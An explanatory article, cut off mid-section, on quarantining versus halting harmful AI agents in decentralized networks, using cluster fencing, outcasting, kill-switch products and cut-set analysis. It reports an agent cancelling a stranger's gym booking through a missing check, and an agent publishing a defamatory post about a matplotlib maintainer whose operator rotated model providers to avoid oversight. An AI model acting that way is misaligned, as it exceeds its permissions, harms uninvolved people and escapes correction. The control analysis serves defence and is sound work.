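# Quarantine versus halting: cutting off or stopping a harmful agent in a decentralized network

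## What is the difference between quarantining an agent and halting it?

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that takes actions through tools, accounts or other programs, such as placing an order, sending a message, moving money or starting another program. Many agents work inside a single company, whose administrators control both what the agent can reach and the machine it runs on. A decentralized agent network has no such administrators, and nobody owns the network or can remove a participant from it. Each agent has an operator, the person or organization that launched it and directs it. The operators are independent, and their agents deal with one another through shared protocols such as Google's A2A. According to Techzine's *MuleSoft Connect AI*, an agent built on A2A can connect with any other A2A agent, and users can combine agents from different providers.

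When an agent in a decentralized network does harm, the other participants can quarantine it by refusing to deal with it, or someone can halt it by stopping it from running. The two look the same to a person who was receiving the agent's messages, because the messages stop arriving. But a quarantined agent may still be running, with its memory, its money and any access that the other participants never controlled.

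### Who can refuse, and who can switch off

Suppose that a bakery uses a buying agent to order flour. The buying agent looks up sellers in a registry, an online directory of agents, and finds a selling agent there. The two settle on a price, and the buying agent pays through a payment service. The selling agent's operator owns very little. It rents the AI model from a model provider, a company that runs the model on its own computers and answers requests over the internet, and it rents a server from a host, the party that controls the machine on which the agent runs. Then the selling agent starts taking money for flour that does not exist. (The example is invented, and real services differ in their terms.)

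The bakery can refuse to buy. It can also switch off its own buying agent, which protects the bakery but not the seller's other customers. The registry can delete the listing so that new buyers no longer find the seller, but a buyer who kept the address can still contact the seller. The payment service can decline transfers and freeze the balance it holds, but it doesn't control money the operator keeps elsewhere.

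It is less clear whether the model provider can halt the selling agent or only quarantine it. The provider can refuse the agent's requests, and could even switch the model off for all its customers, but the program that sends those requests would keep running on someone else's machine. Whether that program can still do anything useful depends on whether it finds another model.

Only the host and the operator in the example can halt the selling agent. The host can end the agent's process or cut the power, and the operator can end the process if it is willing and still in control. The host can also block the server's traffic, which is a refusal like the others. In a quarantine, counterparties withhold their consent. A counterparty is a person, service or agent whose consent a given action needs, such as the bakery in a sale or the payment service in a transfer.

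If the operator has put a second copy of the selling agent on another company's server, even the host can halt only the copy on its own server.

### Defining each by what is true afterwards

An agent is quarantined when other participants refuse to deal with it, though it may go on running. It is halted when an intervention stops the agent, its copies and its sub-agents (further agents it started to do parts of its work) from running. Both definitions depend on the outcome, whatever the intervention is called or intended to do. Ending a process is not a halt if a copy keeps running elsewhere. Freezing an agent's payments is not a halt either, even if the payment service hopes the agent will run out of funds.

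A quarantine therefore depends on how other participants treat the agent, while a halt depends on whether the agent itself is running. A quarantine can be partial, because some participants may honour the decision and others may not. Those who honour it form the compliant network. A halt is more or less all or nothing once the agent's copies are counted. It does not require deletion, so an agent whose files sit unused on a disk has halted for as long as nobody starts it again.

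Neither condition implies the other. The flour seller can be fully quarantined and still running. It can also be halted without being quarantined, as when the operator ends the process one evening but leaves the listing, credentials and payment account in place. If someone restarts the program the next morning, every service will still accept it. Neither condition undoes what the agent has already started. Gulf News' *AI's kill switch* gives the hypothetical case of an agent that sends a payment instruction to another system. Stopping the agent may not cancel the instruction, so someone has to check whether the payment is still pending.

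Applied to the flour seller, the usual interventions sort as follows.

| Intervention | Who can do it | What it achieves | What can continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delisting | The registry | Quarantine | Dealings with anyone who already has the agent's address |
| Revocation (declaring the agent's credential invalid) | Whoever issued the credential | Quarantine | Dealings with services that do not check the credential |
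| Payment freeze | The payment service | Quarantine | Payments by other routes, and any action that costs nothing |
| Blocked traffic | The host, a network company, or each recipient for itself | Quarantine | Work on the machine itself, and traffic by other routes |
| Ended process | The host or the operator | Halt, if no copy or sub-agent runs and nothing restarts it | Copies on other machines |
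| Seized server | The authorities, where they can reach the machine | Halt, on the same condition | Copies on other machines |

The last two rows depend on a condition that someone has to verify. The same problem arises in a much older and more ordinary setting.

### Fencing in computer clusters

A cluster is a group of machines, called nodes, that share the work of a service so that one can take over when another fails. The nodes often share storage too, so if a faulty node keeps writing to the shared disks while its replacement writes to them, the data may be destroyed. The remedy is fencing, which has two forms that correspond closely to quarantining and halting.

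Red Hat's *Fencing*, a chapter in the manual for an older release of its clustering software, describes both halting and quarantining a node. In power fencing, a program on node A uses a power controller to switch off node D. In storage fencing, the program disables node D's port on the switch that connects the machines to their disks. Node D keeps its power and may go on computing, but it can no longer access the shared data. SUSE, another Linux company, distinguishes resource-level fencing, which locks a node out of a particular resource, from node-level fencing, which usually means a reset or a power cut. Red Hat's *Fencing* for Pacemaker, another cluster manager, uses the term "fabric fencing" for cutting a node's access to the network or to a shared disk. Cutting the power is the more common method, and it gave fencing the nickname STONITH, for "Shoot The Other Node In The Head".

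Storage fencing works because the harm engineers want to prevent passes through the shared disk. Blocking the node's access to the disk ends that harm, whatever the node does next. If the node were also sending faulty emails over a separate connection, storage fencing would not stop them.

A faulty node's silence does not prove that it has stopped. The node may have crashed or lost power, but it may also be working normally behind a broken network link. Red Hat points out that, to the other nodes, a power failure is "indistinguishable from loss of network connectivity". Red Hat's *Configure Fencing* concludes that an unresponsive node has not necessarily stopped accessing the data.

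Wrongly assuming that an unresponsive node is dead leads to a failure that engineers call split brain. The cluster starts node D's service on node B while node D, alive but out of contact, continues to run it. If the service is a network address, traffic goes to either machine at random and the address becomes useless. If it is a database, the two copies may diverge or corrupt the data. Clusters therefore wait for confirmation. In Red Hat's older system, the shared file system and its lock manager suspend activity until the fencing program reports success, and then start to recover.

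A fencing device should not depend on the network that the cluster uses, since the cluster will need the device when that network has failed. At least one device for each node must not share the node's power supply. Most importantly, no device may depend on the target functioning properly. Red Hat considers a device that logs in to a node and issues a shutdown command suitable for testing, "but never for production". A stop command is not guaranteed to work if the faulty machine must carry it out itself, and the same is true for agents.

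A node with two power supplies needs a fencing device for each, because switching off only one leaves the machine running. A node with two paths to storage likewise needs a device on each path, because it can still reach storage through any path the administrator misses.

The analogy between a cluster and a decentralized agent network weakens because a cluster has an owner who bought the machines, wired the power switches and knows how many nodes there are. Pacemaker can require, as a general rule, that a group of nodes hold a quorum (normally a majority of the cluster) before it fences another node, which keeps the two halves of a split cluster from fencing each other. A decentralized agent network has no fixed list of members from which to calculate a majority, and no one knows how many copies of an agent exist.

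Quarantine also makes it harder to tell whether an agent has halted. Once participants block an agent, they stop receiving its messages, which were their only sign that it was running, so its silence after a quarantine is not evidence that it has halted.

### Outcasting: enforcement without force

Legal theorists have asked whether members' refusal to cooperate can enforce international law, which has no police force. The same question applies to a network that nobody owns. In *Outcasting*, Hathaway and Shapiro (2011) argue that law does not need physical force behind it, because a community can enforce its rules by denying "the disobedient the benefits of social cooperation and membership". They call this outcasting. Their short summary of the argument on Opinio Juris, also titled *Outcasting*, uses the World Trade Organization as its example. The organization has no officers who could compel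 a state to do anything. Instead, after a ruling, the injured state withdraws trade benefits from the offender in proportion to the harm.

Their historical example is medieval Iceland. From 930 the country had a national assembly, the Allthing, with courts and a legislature, but it had no executive, so there were no police, public prosecutors or officials to carry out sentences. Victims had to bring cases themselves. For a petty offence the court imposed a fine of three marks. A more serious offender became an outlaw, either banished for three years (lesser outlawry) or for life (full outlawry). A man who did not pay his fine faced lesser outlawry, and a lesser outlaw who did not leave the country faced full outlawry. Anyone who sheltered an outlaw or helped him leave risked outlawry too. In a harsh country with scarce resources, the threat of losing their property and their neighbours' help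 was enough to make most people obey.

Iceland's enforcement did involve some force, however. Anyone could kill a full outlaw with impunity, the prosecutor had a duty to do so, and an outlaw could earn a full reprieve by killing three other outlaws. Hathaway and Shapiro therefore describe the Icelandic system as relying primarily, though not exclusively, on outcasting. In agent-network terms, Iceland had a quarantine with a halt as the final step. The halt was hard to carry out because trying to kill a man was dangerous and few were eager to attempt it.

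Hathaway and Shapiro give a test for when refusal works on its own, and it carries over well to networks. Refusal is enough when the benefit depends solely on the people who refuse. A state that stops trading with an offender, for example, needs no cooperation from the offender. Refusal is weaker when the benefit is permission to act, because the outcast can ignore the prohibition. Their example is a substandard oil tanker in port. Under the international convention on pollution from ships, the port state forbids it to sail, but if the crew sails anyway, only physical force will hold the ship. In the flour example, a payment service that declines a transfer is like the state that stops trading. A registry can delete the seller's listing, but if it also tells the seller to stop contacting buyers, it is like a port without a coastguard and can't enforce the order.

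In Opinio Juris' *Comment on Oona Hathaway and Scott Shapiro Outcasting*, the legal scholar Maduro replies that Hathaway and Shapiro misidentify the source of outcasting's power, which he traces to interdependence. States need one another's cooperation whether or not a treaty provides benefits, so exclusion hurts them. He expects outcasting to grow stronger as interdependence increases.

If the power of refusal depends on how much the target needs others, refusal is weaker against a target that needs little from them. Hathaway and Shapiro had conceded this about Burma, which was by then so heavily sanctioned and isolated that other states had few benefits left to withdraw. They observe that one cannot further outcast "a voluntary outcast". Maduro thought that this limit would fade for states. There is no general reason to expect it to fade for agents, whose needs depend on how their operators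 equip them. An operator who owns the server and keeps a copy of the model's files on it has already removed two counterparties in the flour example who could have refused the agent.

Dependence can also keep a participant from refusing to deal with a harmful agent. Antigua won a trade case against the United States over internet gambling and received permission to suspend obligations worth up to 21 million dollars a year. When Hathaway and Shapiro wrote, Antigua had not done so. The United States supplied 58.2 percent of Antigua's imports in 2007, and Antigua stood to lose more from a break in relations than it could gain. A participant that earns much of its income from a harmful agent would face a similar choice.

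### One phrase for both goals

Public debate in 2026 has mostly treated the two goals as one, under the name "kill switch". USA Today's *AI 'kill switch' could shut internet* describes the term as a "catch-all phrase" for guardrails of any type. The article quotes Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organization RAND, who says a switch for a single building might mean pulling a plug, cutting the power or blocking internet access. Pulling the plug or cutting the power would halt an agent that runs only in that building, while blocking internet access would leave it running. The article then gives the goal as revoking an agent's access to systems it should not reach, which is quarantine, even though its examples include cutting the power.

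IT Brew's *Why an AI 'kill switch' is complicated* defines a kill switch as a mechanism that shuts an agent down, but the security specialists it cites mostly recommend controlling access by giving each agent an identity, limiting its permissions, revoking them if necessary, and issuing credentials that expire. One specialist recommends expiring credentials so that "the agents don't operate in perpetuity". But when a credential expires, the agent loses access only to the systems that check it, and can go on operating.

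The *AI Kill Switch Act*, a bill that Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026, also groups stopping a model, ending users' access to it and suspending a single account under "shutdown capability".

The names of commercial products matter more in practice, because a buyer may rely on them. MuleSoft, Salesforce's integration company, sells an "Agent Kill Switch". According to MuleSoft's *Detect and Contain Rogue Agents*, the switch works at a model proxy, a checkpoint between a company's agents and the AI models they use. When an administrator quarantines an agent, the checkpoint compares the identity in each request, character for character, with a list of blocked identities and rejects any match. The administrator can restore access in seconds. This is a useful tool, and "quarantine" is the right word for it. Elsewhere, though,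 MuleSoft promises that customers can "halt the entire fleet under a deny-all policy", but such a policy blocks the agents' requests without stopping the agents from running. Similarly, when a customer "kills" an agent, by MuleSoft's account, the company revokes the agent's tokens and blocks its credentials. The difference between this and a halt may be slight in a firm where every model and tool sits behind such checkpoints, but a decentralized network has no checkpoint that every participant must pass through.

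Okta, which sells identity management software, is more candid about its own kill switch. An administrator disables the agent's record, the application linked to it and the server that authorizes it. The agent can then obtain no new tokens, the digital passes that services check before they accept a request. Tokens it already holds stay valid until they expire, unless an administrator also revokes them. The kill switch is therefore a quarantine that, by default, takes effect with a delay.

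Some tools aim to both halt an agent and quarantine it. According to Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it's now able to shut down rogue AI agents*, the security company has launched an "AI Kill Switch" that terminates an agent, prevents it from restarting and cuts its access to the company's network. The combination makes sense because an agent that is only halted could restart. The termination may be more limited than it sounds, however. According to DQ Channels' *CrowdStrike introduces AI Kill Switch*, the software stops execution at a gateway, and termination on the endpoint (the machine where an agent runs) is "planned next".

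Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned in August 2026 guidance that stopping an agent's own processes may not be enough, Gulf News reports. Emergency controls may also have to restrict network access and break the links between agents and the machines that run their models. Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* proposes testing for both quarantine and halting with a "stand-down drill". The organization orders its agents to stop while they are working as a team, then checks separately whether they can still access its systems and whether they are still doing anything.

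## Which harms depend on the cooperation of others?

Agents do harm in more varied ways than a faulty node with a shared disk. The selling agent in the flour example can't sell anything without a buyer and a payment service, but an agent that floods a server with traffic needs nobody's agreement. So before relying on a quarantine, responders have to list what the harm depends on, then work out who could withhold each item and what could replace it.

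### Attack trees and cut sets

A common tool for making such a list is the attack tree, a diagram with the attacker's goal at the top and the ways of reaching it branching out below. Schneier (1999), in *Attack Trees*, uses the example of a safe. Burglars can pick the lock, learn the combination, cut the safe open, or install it badly so that it opens easily later. These options sit under an OR node, which means the goal is possible if any one of them is. One way to learn the combination is to eavesdrop on the owner, which requires both listening in on a conversation and getting the owner to say the combination during it. Those two steps sit under an AND node, which is possible only if all its parts are. The analyst marks each item at the bottom of the tree as possible or impossible and works upwards. Schneier's marks for his imaginary safe leave two possible attacks, cutting it open and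 bribing the owner.

Responders to a harmful agent would start from the harm rather than from anyone's goal, since an agent may do damage that nobody intended. The survey *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling* (2013) describes a related method, threat trees, in which the analyst likewise begins with a "feared event" and then deduces its causes or consequences.

Reliability engineers use the same AND/OR logic to find a machine's weak points. They call a set of parts a cut set if the machine fails whenever all of those parts fail. Responders to a harmful agent want to prevent the harm, so for them a cut set is a set of inputs whose removal makes the harm impossible. The useful cut sets are the minimal ones, in which every member is needed.

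Refusing one input ends a harm if the harm requires that input and nothing can replace it. If the input has substitutes, participants must refuse all of those too. Because a quarantine consists only of refusals, it can end a harm only if other participants control every input in at least one cut set, meaning a set of inputs whose joint removal ends the harm.

### A fraudulent shop

Suppose an agent runs an online shop that takes money and ships nothing. Agents can probably already handle the business side of such a shop. *OpenClaw is an AI beast* (2026) relays the entrepreneur Nat Eliason's report that his agent, Felix, sold almost $200,000 worth of digital products, such as a PDF guide, in about two months. The figure comes from a dashboard that Eliason himself publishes. Felix runs on OpenClaw, free software that connects an AI model to a user's programs and accounts.

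The fraudulent shop needs a model (M), a host (H), a listing where people find it (L), buyers (B) and a payment route (P). If it needs all five and has only one of each, the fraud F is possible when

F = M AND H AND L AND B AND P

To find the cut sets, turn the expression round and write down when the fraud is impossible:

NOT F = (NOT M) OR (NOT H) OR (NOT L) OR (NOT B) OR (NOT P)

The five terms on the right are the smallest cut sets, {M}, {H}, {L}, {B} and {P}, and each has one member. Either the payment service or the registry that lists the shop could end the fraud on its own.

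Now give the shop a second payment route:

F = M AND H AND L AND B AND (P1 OR P2)

The payment part fails only if both routes fail, because NOT (P1 OR P2) equals (NOT P1) AND (NOT P2). The smallest cut sets are now {M}, {H}, {L}, {B} and {P1, P2}. The first payment service can no longer end the fraud alone, though it can still refuse to handle the money. The registry, the host and the model provider can each still end the fraud alone.

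The same step applies to the other inputs. If the shop could use any of three models, two hosts and four listings, there would still be five minimal cut sets, but the sets for models, hosts and listings would have three, two and four members. Responders need all the members of just one set to cooperate. The set with the fewest members is usually the easiest, but a set of two is a poor choice if one member refuses.

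B stands for many buyers, any one of whom is enough, so it is really (B1 OR B2 OR B3 ...), and the corresponding cut set contains every potential buyer. M also becomes an OR if the operator downloads an open-weight model, an AI model whose files anyone can download and run. The shop can then use either the rented model or the local copy. The pair is still a cut set, but a quarantine cannot remove both because no other participant can withhold the local copy.

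A real network of fake shops shows how much these substitutes matter. It was run by people rather than agents, but had much the same needs. *BogusBazaar* (Marx, 2024) describes a criminal group with more than 75,000 web domains, about 22,500 of them active in April 2024. Since 2021 the shops had processed over a million orders worth an estimated total of more than 50 million dollars, though not every order led to a successful payment. A core team ran the servers, and franchisees ran the shops. A typical server held about 200 shops and often had more than a hundred network addresses. Payments went through PayPal, Stripe and credit card processors, and when one of them blocked a payment page for fraud, the group could swap the page without changing the shop. This is an example of (P1 OR P2) in which the switch was largely automated.

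BogusBazaar could also do harm without any payment service, because some of its payment pages were fakes that collected customers' card details. In some cases the customer entered the details on a fake page, saw an error message, and then landed on a working payment page that charged for goods that never came. If C stands for the fake page, which ran on the group's own infrastructure, the last part of the expression becomes (P1 OR P2 OR C). If every payment company had refused the group, the false sales would have ended, but the group could still have stolen card details.

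Refusing to list a fake shop may work better. Malwarebytes' *Inside a network of 20,000+ fake shops* reports industry data from late 2025 in which fake shops made up 65 percent of all threats blocked on social media, with Facebook and YouTube as the main starting points. If a shop gets most of its visitors from two platforms, those platforms are nearly a cut set. They could block most of its buyers by refusing to list it, though some would still arrive through search results.

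Inputs that look like substitutes may also share a supplier. Suppose that both payment services, A1 and A2, depend on the same bank, K. Then P1 is really (K AND A1), P2 is (K AND A2), and

(K AND A1) OR (K AND A2) = K AND (A1 OR A2)

so {K} is a cut set by itself. Researchers who traced the payments behind email spam looked for such banks, and a later section gives their results. For agents, K may be a company that issues stablecoins, digital tokens that track the dollar. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, find that x402 and similar protocols for payments by agents overwhelmingly use stablecoins, most of which come from a handful of issuers. Two of these, Circle and Tether, can freeze tokens and have done so for sanctions reasons. The issuers have substitutes of their own, however, because decentralized stablecoins such as DAI exist.

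Finally, a substitute may exist but be too expensive. In Schneier's example of the safe, the cheapest attack without special equipment is a $20,000 bribe to someone who knows the combination. If the owner pays that person more, the bribe might rise to $80,000, but the burglars could use threats instead, at a cost of $60,000. Similarly, when one payment route is refused, the shop moves to the next cheapest. If that route costs more than the fraud earns, an operator who wants a profit will give up, but one who wants to cause damage or has someone else's money to spend may carry on.

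### Harms that need consent

Every agent needs a model and a machine. Beyond these, some harms require a counterparty's consent, some require only a victim the agent can reach, and some require neither.

Fraud requires the victim's consent, even though the victim gives it only because of a deception. The bakery agreed to the flour sale and would have refused if it had known about the fraud. Warning buyers can therefore prevent much of the harm that a quarantine would prevent, provided they can recognize the agent when it returns under another name.

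Market manipulation needs a venue that accepts the agent's orders and traders who respond to them. Allen and colleagues cite research in which AI trading agents colluded without communicating directly, and other work in which agents manipulated financial benchmarks or placed deceptive orders. An ordinary exchange can stop such an agent by closing its account. But some trading takes place through smart contracts, programs on a blockchain that carry out any valid request, and the designers of public blockchains try to make it hard for anyone to shut a user out. On such a venue there may be nobody able to refuse the agent's trades, in which case a quarantine that depends on refusal would not stop them.

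An agent that hires people needs workers and a way to pay them. An extreme and so far hypothetical form is what Allen and colleagues call a rogue smart contract, a program that offers a reward for a crime. In their example, someone who plans to vandalize the Washington Monument picks a distinctive detail, a giant red balloon, and sends the contract a sealed record of it. After the crime, the vandal unseals the record. The contract then uses an oracle, a service that supplies blockchain programs with outside information, to have an AI model check whether news reports mention a red balloon. If they do, the contract pays.

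The scheme needs money in the contract (W), someone to commit the crime (T), news reports (N) and an oracle with a model (O):

R = W AND T AND N AND O

The oracle is the natural place for a refusal, since the contract runs by itself and newspapers will go on reporting crimes. Allen and colleagues propose that the model deny service when the risk of abuse is high. To judge that risk, it would need to see the contract's code, because a question about a red balloon looks harmless on its own. They also warn that somebody could set up a rogue oracle without such checks. O would then become (O1 OR O2), and the honest oracle's refusal would no longer be enough to prevent the harm.

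Timing is also a problem because the model judges the evidence after the crime, when a refusal can stop the payment but not the vandalism. A refusal prevents the crime only if the vandal expects it beforehand.

To buy computing power, an agent needs only a seller and a means of payment. There are many sellers, and all of them would have to refuse the agent to prevent the purchase, but there may be fewer means of payment. An agent that pays for its own server must keep buying computing power to run, so refusal might halt it, a possibility that a later section examines.

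### Harms that need only a reachable victim

In August 2026, Willison (2026) quoted an OpenClaw agent that had been trying to get its user off a gym's waiting list. The agent found that the booking website did not check who was cancelling a reservation. It tested this by cancelling the reservation of the person at the top of the list, which moved its user from fourth place to third.

Nobody at the gym agreed to this. The website's software accepted the request only because a check was missing, so the gym was a victim, not a counterparty. The harm required both a flaw in the site and a connection to it. Both would have remained even if a registry had delisted the agent and a payment service had frozen its money. The gym could fix the flaw, and a carrier (a company that transmits the agent's traffic or publishes its content) could have blocked the connection.

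More serious intrusions have the same structure, including the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, which a later section covers. The victim's own refusal is even less effective against a flooding attack. A server that ignores the unwanted traffic can still become unreachable, because the traffic fills the connection before the server can discard it. An upstream carrier has to filter it out.

Model providers can in principle stop attacks that rely on their models by refusing the attacker's requests, but this fails when the attacker can switch to another provider. In February 2026, Amazon's cloud division detailed an attack in which a Russian-speaking attacker used multiple commercial AI services (Krebs on Security, 2026).

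### An agent's attack on a software maintainer

Harassment also needs only a reachable victim, and a case from February 2026 shows how little the victim's refusal can achieve. Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a Python plotting library with about 130 million downloads a month. He describes the case in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a series of posts on his blog, The Shamblog. According to the first post, which is copied on Longterm Wiki, an agent under the name MJ Rathbun submitted a code change to matplotlib. Shambaugh closed the request because the project requires a human who can demonstrate an understanding of any new code. The agent then researched him online and published a post that accused him of prejudice, speculated about his insecurities and presented invented details as fact.

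The agent had attempted two things that depend on others in very different ways. To get its code into matplotlib, it needed the maintainers' consent, and when Shambaugh refused, that was the end of the matter. To publish the attack, it needed a model, a running machine and somewhere to post:

D = (M1 OR M2 ...) AND H AND (S1 OR S2 ...)

Here M1 and M2 are models, H is the machine, and S1 and S2 are sites that would publish the text. Shambaugh's consent does not appear in the expression. His refusal seems to have prompted the attack, since the post was a complaint about it.

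Several parties could have blocked the agent. Maintainers of other projects could each reject its code, but only for their own project, and the agent did go on submitting changes across open-source software. GitHub, the platform where this work takes place, could have done more by suspending the agent's account. Because GitHub also hosted the blog, it could have taken down the post (S1) too, and the agent would then have needed to find another site.

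Each model provider had limited power to stop the agent. In Shambaugh's fourth post, which Longterm Wiki also copies, the operator comes forward anonymously and explains that the agent was an OpenClaw program on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts. The operator switched between models from several providers so that no single company could see everything the agent was doing. A provider that noticed something wrong could have refused the requests it received, but the operator could then have switched to another provider.

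The operator is the only person known to have been able to stop the agent. Whoever controlled the physical machine could also have stopped it, but that was the same person if the virtual machine ran on the operator's own computer. Until the operator came forward, nobody else knew whom to ask. Shambaugh analysed the agent's activity and found that it had published the attack 8 hours into a 59-hour stretch of almost continuous work. The operator kept it running for six days after the post. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down, and that the agent's GitHub account is no longer active.

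How far the agent acted on its own is uncertain. The operator denies having ordered the post or read it beforehand, and Shambaugh believes this, but the evidence is largely one anonymous person's word. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* calls MJ Rathbun an "alleged AI agent" and notes that Moltbook, a social network for agents, contained a large amount of human activity posing as AI behaviour. This uncertainty hardly affects who could have blocked the post, because a post ordered by a person would have needed the same inputs. It matters more for a halt, because an operator who wanted to harass Shambaugh could have started another agent after the first was stopped.

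### Harms that need neither

Some agents can do harm without dealing with anyone else. An agent with a local copy of a model can work on the design of a weapon or generate illegal images on its operator's machine, using only inputs the operator owns, so quarantine cannot stop it. Shambaugh similarly notes that the large AI companies' filters do not help against open models on people's own computers. If the agent rents its model, quarantine is still possible because the provider can refuse service.

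An agent also needs no cooperation from others to do harm through a device it already controls. *Agents of Chaos*, a study of OpenClaw agents from February 2026, describes how developers increasingly give such systems direct access to command lines, files and browsers, so that "they do not merely describe actions, they perform them". An agent that can already delete the files on a machine needs no further permission to do it. Similarly, an agent in charge of a heating system or a factory robot could still misuse it even if every other participant in the network had blocked the agent.

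Every machine depends on somebody to supply its electricity, but cutting the power would end the harm only by halting the agent.

The result also depends on which event the analyst puts at the top of the tree. If that event is the existence of a weapon design, refusal by others cannot prevent it. But if it is somebody building the weapon, the tree also includes inputs such as materials, which suppliers can refuse to provide. Similarly, the images do further harm if the operator distributes them, which requires a carrier.

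### Harm that has already happened

Cut sets apply to harm that is ongoing or has yet to happen, because removing the inputs to a harm does not undo what has already happened. If an agent has published a company's customer records, quarantining or halting it can prevent a further leak, but neither will recover the copies people have already downloaded.

The attack on Shambaugh had a lasting effect of this kind. He estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw online sided with the agent, mostly where people had linked directly to its blog. Ars Technica then covered the story in an article with quotations that an AI tool had invented and attributed to him. The site withdrew the article, but no action against MJ Rathbun could have corrected it. Taking down the agent's post would have kept some new readers from seeing it, but would also have removed evidence. Shambaugh asked GitHub to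 keep the account up as a public record.

Past harm can lead to new harm that someone can still prevent. The customers of BogusBazaar could not get their card details back, but a thief can only spend money with a stolen card if a payment goes through, and the bank can cancel the card. The fraudulent spending is a separate harm with its own tree, and the people who must refuse the payment have no dealings with the original agent.

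### Eleven harms compared

The table applies the method to eleven harms, assuming that the participants can recognize the agent and that everyone who needs to refuse does so. Except where noted, the inputs listed are those needed besides a model and a machine.

| Harm | Inputs needed | Class | Does quarantine suffice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| False sales | A listing, buyers and any one payment route | Consent | Yes, if all payment routes or all listings refuse |
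| Theft of card details through a fake shop | A listing and visitors | Consent | Yes, if all listings or hosts refuse; refusing payments does not help |
| Market manipulation | Funds, a trading venue and other traders | Consent | Yes on a venue that can close the account; doubtful on one open to everybody |
| Paying people to commit crimes | Funds, a willing person and a way to check the result | Consent | Yes, if the refusal comes before the crime or the person expects it |
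| Buying computing power | Any one seller and any one payment route | Consent | Yes, if all sellers or all payment routes refuse |
| Intrusion | A connection and a flaw in the victim's system | Reachable victim | Only if carriers or the victim block the connection; otherwise the victim must fix the flaw |
| Flooding a server | A connection and enough traffic | Reachable victim | Only if carriers filter the traffic |
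| Published harassment | Any one site that will publish it, and readers | Reachable victim | Only if all such sites refuse |
| Weapon design or illegal images on a local machine | A local model and nothing from others | Neither | No |
| Misuse of a device the agent controls | Existing access to the device | Neither | No; someone must halt the agent or take the device away from it |
| Data already leaked | None any longer | Already done | No, and a halt does not undo it either |

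A "yes" in the last column is only as reliable as the list of inputs behind it. Schneier warns that the analyst may always have forgotten an attack, and he advises giving the tree to somebody else to extend, over several months if necessary. An analyst who forgets something the harm requires will underestimate the quarantine, and responders may go to unnecessary trouble. If the analyst forgets a substitute, the quarantine will look sufficient when it is not. Someone who analysed BogusBazaar as a network of false sales, and overlooked the pages that stole card details, would have thought the payment companies could end the harm.

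## How much does a quarantine achieve when some participants ignore it?

Each "yes" in the table of harms is based on the assumption that everyone who needs to refuse does so. In a network that nobody owns, some participants will disagree with the decision, not hear of it or make money by ignoring it. How well the quarantine still works depends mainly on how many willing participants the harmful action needs and whether the agent can keep trying.

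### When one willing participant is enough

Suppose that an action needs the consent of one participant, and that each attempt goes to a participant drawn at random. Let c be the compliance share, the fraction of relevant participants who honour the quarantine. An attempt succeeds with probability 1 − c. To find the expected number of attempts, E, note that the agent always makes one attempt, and with probability c it is then back where it started:

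E = 1 + cE, so E = 1/(1 − c)

If half of the participants refuse to process the agent's transactions, the agent needs two attempts on average to get one through, and if nine in ten refuse, it needs ten. The blockchain Ethereum, for example, adds a new batch of transactions, called a block, about every 12 seconds, and each block gives the agent another attempt.

| Compliance share c | Expected attempts | Expected wait at 12 seconds each | Chance of still waiting after 50 attempts (10 minutes) |
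|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 12 seconds | 0 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 24 seconds | Practically 0 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 2 minutes | 0.5% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 20 minutes | 61% |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 3 hours 20 minutes | 95% |

The chance that n attempts all fail is cⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as n grows for any c below 1, so partial refusal delays the action but doesn't prevent it. The delay grows faster as c approaches 1. Raising c from 0 to 0.5 adds 12 seconds, while raising it from 0.9 to 0.99 adds 18 minutes. Recruiting the last few holdouts therefore adds far more delay than recruiting the first participants, but the holdouts are presumably the hardest to persuade.

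A delay can still stop an action that has a deadline. An agent that must get a bid into an auction within one minute has five attempts on Ethereum. It will miss the deadline 3 percent of the time if c is 0.5 and 59 percent of the time if c is 0.9.

Two assumptions need care when the formula is applied elsewhere. The first is that c measures the share of the agent's chances, so a participant who handles a third of all requests counts for a third, however many participants there are. The second is that the agent draws participants at random, which it may not have to do. Once the fraudulent flour seller has found a payment service that tolerates it, it will return to that service and does not have to search again. For most agent networks, the formula probably overstates what partial refusal achieves.

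### When an action needs many at once

Refusal is much more effective against an action that needs several participants together. If moving money from an account requires approval from seven of its ten signers and four refuse, no number of attempts will succeed. In general, an action that needs a share q of all participants becomes impossible once the refusing share c exceeds 1 − q. If an action needs m randomly drawn participants and all of them must be willing, each attempt succeeds with probability (1 − c)ᵐ, which is about 11 percent when m is ten and a fifth of the network refuses.

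Jiang, Yeo and Wen (2026), in *A contribution to the critique of blockchain censorship*, analyse an attack in which a group of validators, the participants who maintain a blockchain, agrees to ignore all other validators and share the rewards among its members. The attack works only if the group holds enough voting power. Earlier work concluded that every validator does best by joining, since those who stay out lose everything. Jiang and colleagues show that this can be false when a few validators are much larger than the others. For some sizes of coalition, the large validators as a group earn less from the attack than from behaving honestly, because any of them left outside earn nothing. If they decline to join, the many small validators will struggle to collect enough votes. The result comes from a model and from simulations on Ethereum and Solana data, and it assumes that validators care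 only about rewards, but it illustrates how a few refusals can stop a collective action that hundreds of others would support.

### A test on Ethereum

On 8 August 2022 the US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, a set of programs on Ethereum that pool deposits and let users withdraw to a fresh address, so that observers cannot link a withdrawal to its deposit. The Treasury alleged that people had laundered more than 7 billion dollars through Tornado Cash. Nobody could remove them from the blockchain. Use fell sharply (see the next section), but people kept sending transactions to the programs, and researchers measured how long those transactions took to go through.

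Several parties influence what goes into an Ethereum block. For each 12-second slot, the protocol picks one validator at random as the proposer, who has the right to add a block. Most proposers leave the assembly to specialized companies called builders. Builders send finished blocks to relays, which pass the offers on to the proposer, and the proposer signs the most profitable one before seeing the block's contents. A builder can leave a transaction out, and a relay can decline to forward any block that contains it. A proposer can deal only with relays that promise to reject such blocks, or it can build the block itself.

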